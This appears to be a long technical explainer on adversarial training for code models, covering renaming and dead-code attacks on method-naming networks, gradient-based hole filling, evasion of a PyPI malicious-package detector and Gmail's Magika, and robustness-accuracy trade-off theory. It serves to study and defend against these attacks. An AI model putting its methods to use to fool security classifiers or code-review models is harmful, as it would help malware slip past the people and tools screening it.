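# Adversarial training schedules and the robustness–accuracy trade-off in deployed code models

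## What code models are and how they are attacked and hardened

A code model is a machine-learning model that takes program text, or a request for a program, as its input. Some code models suggest function names or flag suspicious files, and others write whole programs. Someone can change the output of any of these models by altering the input in a way that doesn't affect what the program does. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which developers add such altered inputs to the training data so that the model learns to give the right answer on them too. The hardened model sometimes does worse on ordinary code, and engineers call this the trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

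The code models in use in 2026 vary widely in size. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) covers the large models, which are language models that complete, translate, repair and generate code. It also covers products built on them, including GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. Claude Code and Gemini CLI are coding agents, which work from a terminal and carry out tasks that a developer delegates to them.

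The smaller code models include classifiers inside security tools. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) built a detector of malicious packages for PyPI, the public repository from which Python programmers install libraries. The detector is an ensemble of decision trees that uses counts of features such as calls to security-sensitive functions, and they ran it on 91,949 package releases published there over 37 days. Gmail uses a file-type classifier, Magika, in its malware detection. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attack that fooled Magika and a hardened version that the researchers put into production with Google's engineers. Magika handles files of every kind, so it is only marginally a code model.

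The difference in size determines who can harden a model. A security team can retrain a tree ensemble, but a company that rents access to a closed model cannot change its weights. Most controlled comparisons of adversarial training used models far smaller than today's coding agents, so applying their results to those agents is an extrapolation.

### Tasks and scores

In method naming, also called code summarisation, a model receives the body of a function and predicts its name. Researchers score the prediction with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of words in the predicted name that are correct) and recall (the fraction of words in the true name that the prediction contains). If the true name is `sortByDate` and the model predicts `sortByName`, two of the three words match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3.

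Clone detection is the task of deciding whether two pieces of code do the same job. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, distinguish four types of clone, from copies that differ only in comments and spacing to fragments with dissimilar syntax and the same function. F1 is used here too, calculated over the pairs that a detector marks as clones. Vulnerability detection is a similar yes-or-no task, in which a model decides whether a function contains a security flaw. For malicious packages, Montaruli and colleagues report recall at a fixed rate of false alarms, because a tool that raises too many is useless to the people who review its alerts.

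Completion means continuing unfinished code. In generation from a prompt, the model writes a program from a description in ordinary language. This is usually scored by pass@1, the share of problems for which the model's first attempt passes automatic tests. HumanEval, a common benchmark, has 164 such problems in Python. Coding agents are scored by resolve rate, the share of runs in which the agent's patch fixes a reported bug in a real repository without breaking any tests that passed before. A point of F1 is not equivalent to a point of pass@1, because F1 gives partial credit for a partly correct name, while a program must pass all its tests to count towards pass@1.

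### Same behaviour, different prediction

Here is a short Python function, with its name hidden as a method-naming model would receive it:

```python
def f(words):
    count = 0
    for w in words:
        if w.startswith("a"):
            count += 1
    return count
```

The next version has a new name for one variable, and an extra statement that never runs:

```python
def f(words):
    packet = 0
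    for w in words:
        if w.startswith("a"):
            packet += 1
    if False:
        socket_timeout = 30
    return packet
```

Both versions return the same number for every list of words, because renaming a local variable consistently doesn't change what a Python program does, and the line under `if False` cannot execute. A model's prediction is not guaranteed to stay the same. The model was trained on code that people wrote, in which `count` is good evidence of a function that counts things, while `packet` and `socket_timeout` appear in networking code. If the prediction depends more on those words than on the loop, changing them will change the prediction.

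In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) showed how far small edits can move the predictions of code2vec, a neural network that predicts method names. Given a Java function that sorts an array, the model predicted "sort" with a probability of 98.54%. Renaming the variable `array` to `ttypes` changed the prediction to "contains", at 99.97%. Adding an unused variable named `upperhexdigits` to the original function changed it to "escape", at 100%. The researchers had picked both wrong answers beforehand, which makes these targeted attacks. Across three model architectures and two languages, their targeted attacks succeeded up to 89% of the time, and attacks that aimed for any wrong answer succeeded up to 94% of the time.

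A change of this kind is called a semantics-preserving transformation. Under the strict definition in *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the original and transformed programs must, on every possible input, return the same value or raise the same exception, have the same effects on the outside world, and either both halt or both run forever. No general method can prove this for arbitrary programs, so researchers rely on rules with safety conditions and on testing. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their 14 transformations at every eligible place in three Python projects and ran nearly 43,000 tests, and no test's outcome changed. This is strong evidence that the transformations preserved behavior in those projects, but it is limited by the tests' coverage.

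Xu and colleagues assembled 51 operators for changing programs and sorted them by the form of the edit: reordering (`a+b` becomes `b+a`), redundancy (`5` becomes `5+0`) and replacement (`a<b` becomes `b>a`). Many such edits also occur in ordinary maintenance, so a model can receive an "adversarial" program without an attacker. *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a benchmark for program repair by language models, has eight transformations that match everyday habits of Java programmers, such as renaming during a clean-up and adding log messages or error handling.

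In image recognition, by contrast, an attacker slightly changes the intensity of each pixel. A single number, usually written ε, caps the size of the change, and a person can't see a change below the cap. Program text has no such scale, because even one renamed variable is visible. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) therefore requires transformations to preserve the program's behaviour instead of capping their size, and limits the attacker to *k* transformations.

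The number of edits is a poor stand-in for ε. Xu and colleagues found that more edits did not necessarily cause larger losses, and that two methods of making the same kind of edit, in the same places and the same number, could expose different errors. Visibility still matters a little. When Mahmud and colleagues planted too much decoy code in a repository, coding agents often detected the tampering and restored the earlier version, so the researchers had to limit the number of decoys.

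### The training objective

Standard training uses unaltered data only. It looks for weights θ that make the average loss *L*, a measure of error, as small as possible over pairs of a program *x* and its correct answer *y*, drawn from a distribution *D*:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in what they describe as the first method of adversarial training for neural models of code, adapted an objective from work on images:

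$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{q\in Q^{k}} L(\theta,q(x),y)\Big]$$

*Q*ᵏ is the set of all sequences of *k* transformations, including details such as a variable's new name, and *q(x)* is the program after one such sequence. The inner step holds the weights fixed and searches for the sequence that produces the highest loss. The outer step then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The label *y* stays the same because the transformations preserve the program's behavior. The steps have to alternate because a different sequence may produce the highest loss once the weights change. Finding the true maximum is infeasible for realistic programs, so developers use the worst sequence that a limited search finds.

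Developers often mix altered and unaltered examples. One way to write this is to give the altered ones a weight α between 0 and 1:

$$(1-\alpha)\,L(\theta,x,y)+\alpha\max_{q\in Q^{k}}L(\theta,q(x),y)$$

Setting α to 0 gives standard training, and setting it to 1 gives the objective of Ramakrishnan and colleagues. The adversarial share can mean either the weight α or the fraction of training examples that are altered.

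Clean accuracy is a model's score on unaltered inputs, using whatever metric the task uses, and robust accuracy is the same score on attacked or perturbed inputs. The table gives both for three models, before and after adversarial training. The first two, seq2seq and code2seq, are neural networks for method naming, evaluated here on a Java dataset.

| Model | Source | Score | Clean, standard → adversarial training | Under attack, standard → adversarial training |
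|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq | Ramakrishnan and colleagues | F1 | 37.8 → 40.7 | 23.3 → 32.0 |
| code2seq | Ramakrishnan and colleagues | F1 | 41.4 → 43.6 | 24.6 → 31.6 |
| Tree ensemble for malicious packages | Montaruli and colleagues | Recall at 1% false alarms | 95.27 → 95.64 | 24.30 → 86.81 |

Clean accuracy did not fall in any of the three, so the trade-off is not inevitable. It does appear elsewhere, sometimes only when a model is run outside the benchmark. When Montaruli and colleagues ran their detector on 80 days of live PyPI uploads, the hardened version caught six more obfuscated malicious packages than the standard one (65 against 59) and two fewer of those without obfuscation. These differences are too small to support firm conclusions, but the packages without obfuscation were more common. Of the 254 malicious packages that at least one version found, only 66 showed the obfuscation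 in question.

### Worst-case attacks, random changes and altered prompts

The max in the objective takes a lot of computation. Drawing alterations at random and training or testing on those takes less, but random alterations are much weaker than searched ones. Ramakrishnan and colleagues wrapped function bodies in a redundant error-handling block. The F1 of the standard seq2seq model fell by 2.5 points when the variable in that block had a random name, and by 9.4 points when a search chose the name to raise the loss. For most of their transformations, the searched version did 2 to 15 times as much damage as the random one.

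A good score under random changes is therefore only weak evidence that a model will withstand an attacker. Mahmud and colleagues tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 and three other models on altered repositories drawn at random. The resolve rate fell by a statistically significant amount in 6 of 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark, and the largest average drop was 6.7 percentage points. They present these figures as lower bounds, since an adversary who could learn from the agent's failures would do at least as much harm.

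Much recent work on large models alters the request instead of the program. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) give the example of some models leaving out required checks when "return the sorted list" is reworded as "give back the list in order". They made 32 training sets with typos, synonyms and rewritten sentences, and fine-tuned six models on each. Relative degradation, the share of clean accuracy that a model loses under perturbation, usually fell by around 4% to 6%, and pass@1 on clean prompts usually fell by around 1% to 3% compared with fine-tuning on unaltered data. Liu and colleagues describe the method as aligned with adversarial training, but they prepared the perturbed data in advance by type and ratio instead of searching during training for the wording that each model handled worst.

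Frontier models are sensitive to such noise as well. In *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added typos to the HumanEval prompts. GPT-5's pass@1 fell from 97.6% to 87.8%, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 98.2% to 95.1%. With synonyms instead of typos, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.6 points, which is one of HumanEval's 164 problems.

Perturbing a prompt can also change its meaning, whereas semantics-preserving transformations of a program do not change what the program does. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, synonym-substitution software turned "three positive integers" into "trinity positive integers" and a "number of pairs" into a "telephone number of pairs". In another, simulated typos garbled the name of the function that the model had to complete. Part of a drop in performance on perturbed prompts may therefore come from damage to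 the task rather than a weakness in the model. This makes robustness figures for prompts hard to compare with those for programs, even when both come from papers on "robustness training".

### Three decisions for a maintainer

Hardening a code model through adversarial training requires choosing how many adversarial examples to include. Too few may leave the model as fragile as before, while too many can crowd out the ordinary code that makes up most of its work. Montaruli and colleagues tried ten proportions, from 10% to 100% of the altered packages they had generated, before settling on 20%.

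The developer also chooses when to introduce altered programs during training and how often to replace them. They can be included from the first epoch (one full pass over the data) or added once the model has learned the task on clean code. The developer then sets how many epochs pass before new attacks generate replacements. This matters because the old programs were the worst case for weights that have since changed. There is less evidence on timing than on the share of altered programs. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned 198 models to compare perturbation types, ratios and dataset sizes, but they list adversarial training schedules among the things their study left out.

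A deployed model stays the same between retrainings, while code and attackers change. The detector of Montaruli and colleagues, with or without adversarial training, caught about 95% of malicious packages on a benchmark from autumn 2023 and about 69% on PyPI uploads from the last months of 2024. They attribute the gap to the benchmark not representing real uploads, and the year between the two datasets may have added to it. Retraining on newer packages can address both causes, but it requires another training run, and the updated model may misclassify packages that the old one classified correctly.

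## How adversarial programs are generated during training

The computation needed to generate an adversarial program limits how many a developer can include in training and how often the developer can replace them. Ramakrishnan and colleagues developed a method for generating these programs during training. They released it in 2020, and the published version, with Jordan Henkel as first author, appeared in 2022 at SANER, a software engineering conference. The method applies a sequence of *k* transformations to a program, leaving gaps in the code. It then uses the model's gradient to fill the gaps with words that raise the model's loss, and keeps the version with the highest loss.

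### Programs with holes

The gaps are called holes. Each stands for a variable name or a piece of text that can be anything without affecting what the function returns. Seven of the eight transformations create a hole.

| Transformation | Edit | What fills the hole |
|---|---|---|
| Add dead code | Puts a declaration that never runs at the start or end | The name of the declared variable |
| Rename a local variable | Changes one variable, picked at random | The new name |
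| Rename a parameter | Changes one parameter, picked at random | The new name |
| Rename a field | Changes one field of the object, picked at random | The new name |
| Replace true or false | Turns `true` into a comparison of a string with itself | The string |
| Unroll a loop | Writes out one step of a `while` loop | No hole |
| Wrap in an error handler | Encloses the whole function and passes any error on | The name of the error variable |
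| Insert a print statement | Prints a string at the start or end | The string |

Two of these transformations do not strictly preserve semantics. Adding a print statement changes the program's output, and renaming a field is safe only if the rest of the class is updated to match. Both edits leave the function's original name correct, which is what matters for training a method-naming model.

Take the function from the previous section that counts words beginning with "a". With *k* = 2, one possible sequence inserts a print statement and then renames the variable `count`:

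```python
def f(words):
    print("HOLE_1")
    HOLE_2 = 0
    for w in words:
        if w.startswith("a"):
            HOLE_2 += 1
    return HOLE_2
```

### Filling the holes with a gradient step

To look for the word that raises the loss most when placed in a hole, Ramakrishnan and colleagues adapted an attack by Yefet and colleagues that estimates the effect of every word in the model's vocabulary at once. Trying each word separately would take 15,000 runs of the model for a single hole, because the models in this study had an input vocabulary of 15,000 words and word pieces.

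A neural network receives each word as a vector with one entry per vocabulary item, all zero except for a single 1. Usually the software uses the position of that 1 to look up the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. Ramakrishnan and colleagues replace the lookup with a matrix multiplication, which gives the same result but lets them calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the input vector. They run the model once on the program with placeholders in its holes, calculate the loss, and propagate it back to the input. This produces a number for every position *i* and word *w* that estimates how much the loss would rise if the input at *i* moved towards *w*.

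A variable usually occurs more than once and must have the same name each time, so the method averages over all the positions *P* where the hole occurs:

$$w^{*}=\arg\max_{w}\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_{i,w}}$$

Here *v* is the input written as vectors, and *w\** is the word that goes into the hole. In the example, `HOLE_2` occurs three times. Suppose the three numbers for `packet` are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, and those for `total` are 0.6, −0.2 and −0.1. The averages are 0.3 and 0.1, so `packet` fills the hole, even though `total` has the highest single value. Two different holes cannot get the same word, since giving two variables the same name could break the program.

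The gradient describes the effect of small movements away from the placeholder, but swapping in a whole word is a large movement, so the word with the highest average may not be the most harmful. The method's final step only partly corrects for this, because it compares the actual losses of the finished programs, but each program contains just one choice of word per hole. The gradient calculation also needs access to the model's weights.

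### Why the full search costs too much

Choosing among sequences of transformations is harder than filling holes. Ramakrishnan and colleagues proved that finding the transformations with the highest loss is, in general, PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Their proof starts from a known hard problem about finite automata, simple machines that read a string letter by letter and accept or reject it. The problem is to decide whether any single string is accepted by all the automata in a set. They write a program whose variables hold the automata's current states, let each transformation stand for reading one letter, and set the loss to 1 only when every automaton accepts. Finding the highest loss would therefore show whether such a string exists.

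That proof concerns an artificial program and sequences of any length. For short sequences of ordinary edits, the search is finite, and the practical obstacle is how fast it grows with the sequence length *k*. Eight transformations give 8 sequences at *k* = 1, 64 at *k* = 2 and 32,768 at *k* = 5, for every program in the training set. Even these counts leave out most of the possible programs, because each renaming applies to one random variable and each hole receives one word.

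In the study, applying ten transformation sequences to each of 20,000 test programs took 10 minutes. Filling the holes in the resulting 200,000 programs for code2seq took 120 minutes, and scoring the results took another hour. At that rate, filling the holes for all 32,768 sequences on 150,000 training programs would take more than five years, and the developer would have to repeat the work whenever the model's weights had changed enough to matter. With *k* = 1, filling the holes would take about half a day.

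Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore trained only at *k* = 1 and made three further savings.

*Semantic Robustness of Models on Source Code* applies the transformations before training begins. The transformations don't depend on the model's weights, so the same programs with holes can be used throughout training, and only the words that fill the holes need to change. The paper's code repository stores each training example as the original program, the correct name and a numbered series of transformed variants.

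The researchers also chose one transformation for a whole batch, the group of programs that the model processes before each update of its weights. The training objective uses the worst transformation for each program separately. Suppose that a batch has two programs, that renaming a variable gives losses of 4 and 1, and that adding dead code gives 2 and 3.5. The researchers' method would choose dead code because its total loss is 5.5, compared with 5 for renaming, even though renaming is worse for the first program. The model therefore trains against a slightly weaker attack than the one in the objective. In testing, the researchers kept the worst version of each program.

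The last way to save time was to generate new adversarial programs, by refilling the holes, only once every τ epochs. This attack interval was one epoch for seq2seq and two for code2seq, on which the attack runs more slowly.

### Adversarial programs go out of date

Between rounds, the holes contain words that were chosen to damage an earlier version of the model. If a batch contained 32 programs, one epoch over 150,000 programs would take about 4,700 weight updates. Near the end of an epoch, seq2seq would be training on words chosen thousands of updates earlier, and code2seq on words up to twice as old. By then the model may have learned to ignore `packet` and become sensitive to another name that no training program contains.

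Only the words inside each edit become outdated in this way. Training still compares the eight transformations on each batch using the current weights, so the type of edit stays current. The effect on the finished model is harder to judge, because the two architectures had different intervals and the comparison didn't vary the interval alone. *CLAWSAT* (Jia, Srikant and colleagues, 2022) later treated the interval as a setting to tune, under the name staggered adversarial training.

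### What the training achieved

The experiment used four datasets for method naming, two in Java (c2s/java-small and csn/java) and two in Python (csn/python and sri/py150). To limit computation, the researchers drew from each dataset 150,000 programs for training, 10,000 for validation and 20,000 for testing. Seq2seq takes a function as a sequence of word pieces. Code2seq also takes paths through the syntax tree, which represents the function's grammatical structure.

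Each model was trained in four ways: standard training, dataset augmentation, and two forms of adversarial training. Dataset augmentation adds transformed programs without looking for the most damaging ones. Both forms of adversarial training picked the transformation with the highest loss for each batch, but one filled the holes with random words and the other used the gradient to choose the words. The training loss combined original and adversarial programs, with a weight λ of 0.4 on the originals. The two architectures responded differently on csn/python.

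| Model | Training | Clean F1 | F1 under attack, *k* = 1 | F1 under attack, *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq | Standard | 28.9 | 16.2 | 10.4 |
| seq2seq | Augmentation | 29.8 | 20.9 | 14.4 |
| seq2seq | Adversarial, random words | 36.6 | 29.8 | 25.3 |
| seq2seq | Adversarial, gradient | 36.2 | 32.2 | 29.4 |
| code2seq | Standard | 37.4 | 21.0 | 15.6 |
| code2seq | Augmentation | 36.8 | 20.8 | 15.8 |
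| code2seq | Adversarial, random words | 37.6 | 22.5 | 17.6 |
| code2seq | Adversarial, gradient | 37.3 | 23.8 | 20.6 |

Gradient-based adversarial training nearly doubled seq2seq's F1 under a one-step attack and raised its clean F1 by 7.3 points. Code2seq's F1 rose 2.8 points under attack and fell 0.1 points on clean code. The gap between the two models was widest on this dataset, but code2seq gained less robustness than seq2seq on all four datasets. The published abstract describes code2seq as harder to make robust than the simpler seq2seq.

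Some of that difference may come from the longer attack interval. After standard training, code2seq also lost more F1 than seq2seq to one-step attacks with random words (11 to 12 points, compared with 5 to 9). Better words in the holes would not obviously fix this weakness, because wrapping a function in an error handler also changes its syntax tree, which code2seq takes as input. A maintainer who expects attacks might do better with seq2seq, the simpler architecture. On csn/python, hardened seq2seq scored 1.1 points lower than hardened code2seq on clean programs but 8.4 points higher under attack.

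### Why clean F1 rose

Clean F1 rose in seven of the eight model-dataset combinations when training used the gradient to choose words, and in all eight when it used random words. For seq2seq, the average gain over the four datasets was 5.8 points with either method. The search for damaging words therefore can't explain the gain on clean code. More likely, the altered programs helped by adding variety. A model that sees the same function with many different variable names has to depend more on the rest of the function. This variety may have mattered more because the researchers had cut the datasets to between a fifth and just over a third of their original size. The published abstract also reports that the robust models did better on data from sources they had not trained on, which fits this explanation, though they were not clearly better when transferred to another programming language.

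Augmentation also added altered programs, but it raised seq2seq's clean F1 by only 0.4 points on average. The amount of variety, the choice of the hardest transformation for each batch, or the way the loss combines original and altered programs must therefore also have mattered. The experiment doesn't separate these factors, so a developer can't attribute a rise in clean accuracy to the computationally intensive part of the method.

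Gradient training improved robustness more than training with random words did. Under a one-step gradient attack, seq2seq gained an average of 13.9 points from gradient training and 10.5 from random words, while code2seq gained 5.9 and 3.0. Random words take almost no computation to generate, and they don't go out of date as the model's weights change. A team with little computing power could start with random words and get roughly three quarters of the gain from gradient training for a model like seq2seq, or half for one like code2seq.

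According to the published abstract, robust training beat plain augmentation in every evaluation. The 2020 results contain one small exception among 32 comparisons under attack. On c2s/java-small, the augmented seq2seq model scored 31.7 against five random transformations, while the gradient-trained version scored 31.3.

### Training on one edit, facing five

The hardened models were trained only on single transformations, but they kept most of their advantage when the attack grew from one step to five, though they lost some accuracy. On csn/java, standard seq2seq fell from 17.2 to 9.8 and the hardened version from 32.8 to 29.7. In all eight combinations of model and dataset, gradient training at *k* = 1 improved F1 more against five-step attacks than against one-step attacks. This is probably because the five steps come from the same eight transformations, each of which the model has already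 seen on its own. The result is weak evidence of robustness to unfamiliar kinds of edits.

The five-step attack also tested only a sample of the possible sequences. Trying all 32,768 was as impractical in testing as in training, so the researchers drew ten at random for each program and kept the most damaging one. Drawing more on csn/java lowered the F1 of hardened seq2seq further, from 29.7 with ten sequences to 28.5 with twenty and 27.4 with fifty, though each additional ten lowered it by less. The reported scores at *k* = 5 are therefore a little too high, by at least two points in this case. The benefit of hardening is not in doubt, because 27.4 is still far above the 9.8 that the standard model scored with ten sequences.

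### Searching for the place as well as the word

The method searches for damaging words but chooses at random where in the program to use them. In a function with six local variables, for example, it renames one at random, and the model may hardly depend on that one. *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs Using Optimized Obfuscations* (Srikant, Liu and colleagues, 2021) first replicated the 2020 F1 results, then added a search over these places, which it calls sites.

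One method assigns each site in the program a variable, which is 1 if the attack changes that site and 0 if not, with at most *k* variables set to 1. Gradient-based optimization needs continuous variables, so the method lets these variables and the weights on candidate words take any value between 0 and 1. It optimizes the site variables while holding the word weights fixed, then optimizes the word weights while holding the site variables fixed, and finally samples a definite set of sites and words from the result. Because the loss changes sharply from one candidate to the next, the method smooths it by averaging over ten slightly shifted copies of the input.

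They tested this on 2,800 Python functions that standard seq2seq had named correctly, and measured the share of correct output words that the attack turned into wrong ones. When each attack changed one site, the 2020 attack succeeded on 19.87% of the words and theirs on 30.25%. With five sites, the rates were 37.50% and 51.68%. Picking both the site and the word at random succeeded on none. The random-word attack of Ramakrishnan and colleagues did more damage than this fully random choice, partly because it kept the most damaging of several transformations.

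Srikant and colleagues then used each attack to generate programs for adversarial training, and attacked the resulting models at one site.

| Training | Success of the 2020 attack | Success of the attack with site search |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.87% | 30.25% |
| Adversarial, 2020 attack | 17.99% | 19.11% |
| Adversarial, attack with site search | 12.73% | 13.75% |

The model trained on the stronger attack resisted both attacks better, including the weaker one, which it had not trained on. So seq2seq hardened by the 2020 method still had weaknesses that a better search during training would have removed. These percentages don't include clean F1, so they don't show whether the extra robustness reduced accuracy on ordinary code. The extra robustness did require more computation, because each round of the search updates the places and the words separately, and the smoothing multiplies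 the number of loss calculations. For training, Srikant and colleagues recommend stopping after one to three rounds.

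## Why hardening can lower clean accuracy

Adversarial training raised clean F1 in most of the method-naming runs of Ramakrishnan and colleagues, but in image recognition it often lowers clean accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) reports results on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. The standard network classified 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 87.3% for a network hardened by a common form of adversarial training. The main explanations for this loss come from work on images and apply only partly to code.

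### Useful features that an attacker can change

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed an artificial task in which the loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable. Each example has a label, +1 or −1 with equal chance. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, each a random number with variance 1 and a mean of η when the label is +1 or −η when it is −1, where η is small. A single weak feature is almost useless, but averaging many of them cancels out the noise. With *d* weak features, the sign of the average matches the label more than 99% of the time once η reaches 3/√*d*, which is only 0.03 for 10,000 features.

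A model trained for clean accuracy will use the weak features, since they give 99% accuracy and the strong feature gives 95%. If an attacker can shift every feature by 2η, or 0.06, the shift is much smaller than the noise but still moves each weak feature's mean from one side of zero to the other. The average of the weak features then indicates the wrong label, and the accuracy of a model that uses it falls below 1%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 doesn't change its sign. A model that uses only this feature scores 95% with or without an attack.

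No cleverer model can have the best of both. Write *p* for the reliability of the strong feature, here 0.95. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With *p* = 0.95 this is 19δ, so a model with 99% clean accuracy can score at most 19% under attack, and one with 96% at most 76%. This is because an attacked example with label +1 looks just like an ordinary example with label −1 whose strong feature happens to be wrong. The two need opposite answers, so a model that gets the attacked example right gets the ordinary one wrong. Ordinary examples of this kind are rare (5% against 95%), so giving up one point of clean accuracy can add as much as 19 points of robustness. More training data would not remove this conflict, because it comes from the task itself.

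### Variable names as such a feature

Names in code resemble the weak features, since they help prediction and an attacker can change them freely. Yefet and colleagues tried a simple attack on code2vec that needs no access to the model. To make the model predict `mergeFrom`, the attacker uses counts from the training data to find the variable name that occurs most exclusively in functions called `mergeFrom`, then gives that name to a variable in the target function. This changed the prediction to `mergeFrom` for about 91% of the functions, compared with about 90% for the gradient-based attack. Counting also did better on three of the other nine target names. The association between a variable name and a function name therefore helps the model predict, but is often enough to mislead it.

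An invented example shows what giving up names would cost. Suppose that a model that uses names scores 90% on clean functions and 30% on attacked ones, and that a model that ignores names scores 80% on both. If a fraction *q* of inputs is attacked, the first model scores

$$0.9(1-q)+0.3q=0.9-0.6q$$

This equals 0.8 when *q* is 1/6, so the second model is better when more than one input in six is attacked. In general, the break-even share of attacked inputs is the clean accuracy lost divided by the sum of that loss and the robust accuracy gained, which here is 10 / (10 + 50). This formula assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary mistake, the break-even share is lower.

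Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors in a similar way:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share of these inputs that the model gets right but that are close enough to its decision boundary for a permitted change to cause a mistake. In the invented example, the model that uses names has a natural error of 10% and a boundary error of 60%, while the model that ignores them has 20% and 0%.

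Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each kind of error:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),y)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{x'}L(f(x),f(x'))\Big]$$

The first term is the usual loss on the unaltered input *x*. The second, weighted by 1/λ, penalises any difference between the model's outputs on *x* and on *x′*, the most damaging altered version of *x*. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, robust accuracy rose from 91.1% to 95.7% and clean accuracy fell by only a quarter of a percentage point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that MNIST is the easier task. The clean accuracy lost on one task does not reliably predict the loss on another.

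### Can one model have both?

One objection to applying this reasoning to code is that renaming a variable leaves the correct answer unchanged, so a single model could in principle use names when they are accurate and the rest of the function when they are misleading. Raghunathan and colleagues similarly argue that people cannot see the changes made to images, so a person is already a classifier that is both accurate and robust. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is not intrinsic for image data because the classes are separated.

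The artificial examples are also open to challenge. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) considers an example from Tsipras and colleagues' task whose label is +1 but whose strong feature points to −1. After the attack, all the evidence points to −1, which is then the more probable label. Under the paper's definition, this is not a proper adversarial example, though the paper acknowledges that other definitions may lead to other conclusions. A toy example from Zhang and colleagues has the same weakness. They divide a line into strips with alternating labels and let the attacker move a point into the next strip, where the correct label is different.

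Tsipras and colleagues argue that even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, a model may get its high accuracy from features that people ignore, and robust training would stop it from using those features.

For code, much depends on the function. The array-sorting function that Yefet and colleagues attacked still sorts when its variable is called `ttypes`, and a good enough model could see that from the loops. But consider this one:

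```python
def f(price):
    return price * 0.2
```

Suppose one programmer writes a function called `tax` with a parameter called `price`, and another writes a function called `tip` with the same body but a parameter called `bill`. Renaming `price` to `bill` makes the model's input for the first function identical to its input for the second, so no model can predict `tax` for one and `tip` for the other. The rename preserves the function's behaviour but removes the only evidence of what its author meant. For functions like this, the argument of Tsipras and colleagues holds regardless of how much data there is.

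So the counter-argument holds only if the function body contains the answer and the model can detect misleading names. Suppose the model in the invented example has a filter that hides suspicious names. The filter catches 75% of attacked functions and wrongly flags 5% of unattacked ones, its mistakes are unrelated to how hard a function is to name, and the model scores 80% whenever names are hidden. Clean accuracy is then 89.5% and attacked accuracy is 67.5%. Overall, the filtered model is more accurate than the model that uses all names if more than about 1.3% of inputs are attacked, and more accurate than the model that ignores names if less than about 43% are.

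These figures are for an attacker who does not adapt. An attacker who knows about the filter will look for misleading names that pass it. The name `bill` would pass any filter because it fits the function.

### Losses from too little data

Raghunathan and colleagues found that clean accuracy can fall even when a perfect model exists and every altered example has the correct label. They proved this for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. Among all the weights that fit the training data exactly, their training method uses the ones with the smallest sum of squares.

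The paper's simplest case can be illustrated with numbers. There are three inputs, and the true weights on the first two are 1 and 0. The only training example involves just the third input, so the learner has no information about the first two and gives both a weight of 0. Now suppose we add an example in which the first two inputs are 1, the third is 0, and the correct answer is 1. The first two weights must now add up to 1, and the learner chooses 0.5 for each because that gives the smallest sum of squares. This reduces the error in the first weight from 1 to 0.5 but increases the error in the second from 0 to 0.5. If the first input has a variance of 1 in ordinary data and the second has a variance of 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.75.

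The extra example was correct, but the learner had too little data to determine which weight to credit. With examples that determine all the weights, the accuracy loss disappears. In code, the equivalent would be a model that stops depending on names and gives too much weight to another pattern that happened to fit the training set, such as function length.

This account predicts that the loss in clean accuracy shrinks as the dataset grows, and Raghunathan and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues had observed an apparently opposite trend. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on MNIST, but the gain turned into a loss as they added more. The two results are compatible if the loss first grows and then shrinks, and Raghunathan and colleagues cite a concurrent proof by Min and colleagues of this pattern for weak attacks.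 A gain in clean F1 on a reduced dataset, like the one Ramakrishnan and colleagues used, may therefore disappear on the full dataset.

If lack of data is the cause, extra unlabelled data should help. Raghunathan and colleagues tested robust self-training, in which a standard model labels new examples and a second model then trains on both sets and on adversarial versions of them. With 500,000 unlabelled images, this raised the hardened network's clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and its robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. Some of the loss in clean accuracy remained, since a standard network that used the same extra images reached 96.4%.

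### Defences for code2vec

Yefet and colleagues compared several ways to make code2vec depend less on misleading names. Two of them replace every variable with an "unknown" symbol, one only when the model is in use and the other during training as well.

Outlier detection is similar to the filter in the invented example. It measures how far each variable's vector lies from the average of the other names and literal values in the function. If the most distant variable is farther away than a set threshold, the detector hides only that variable.

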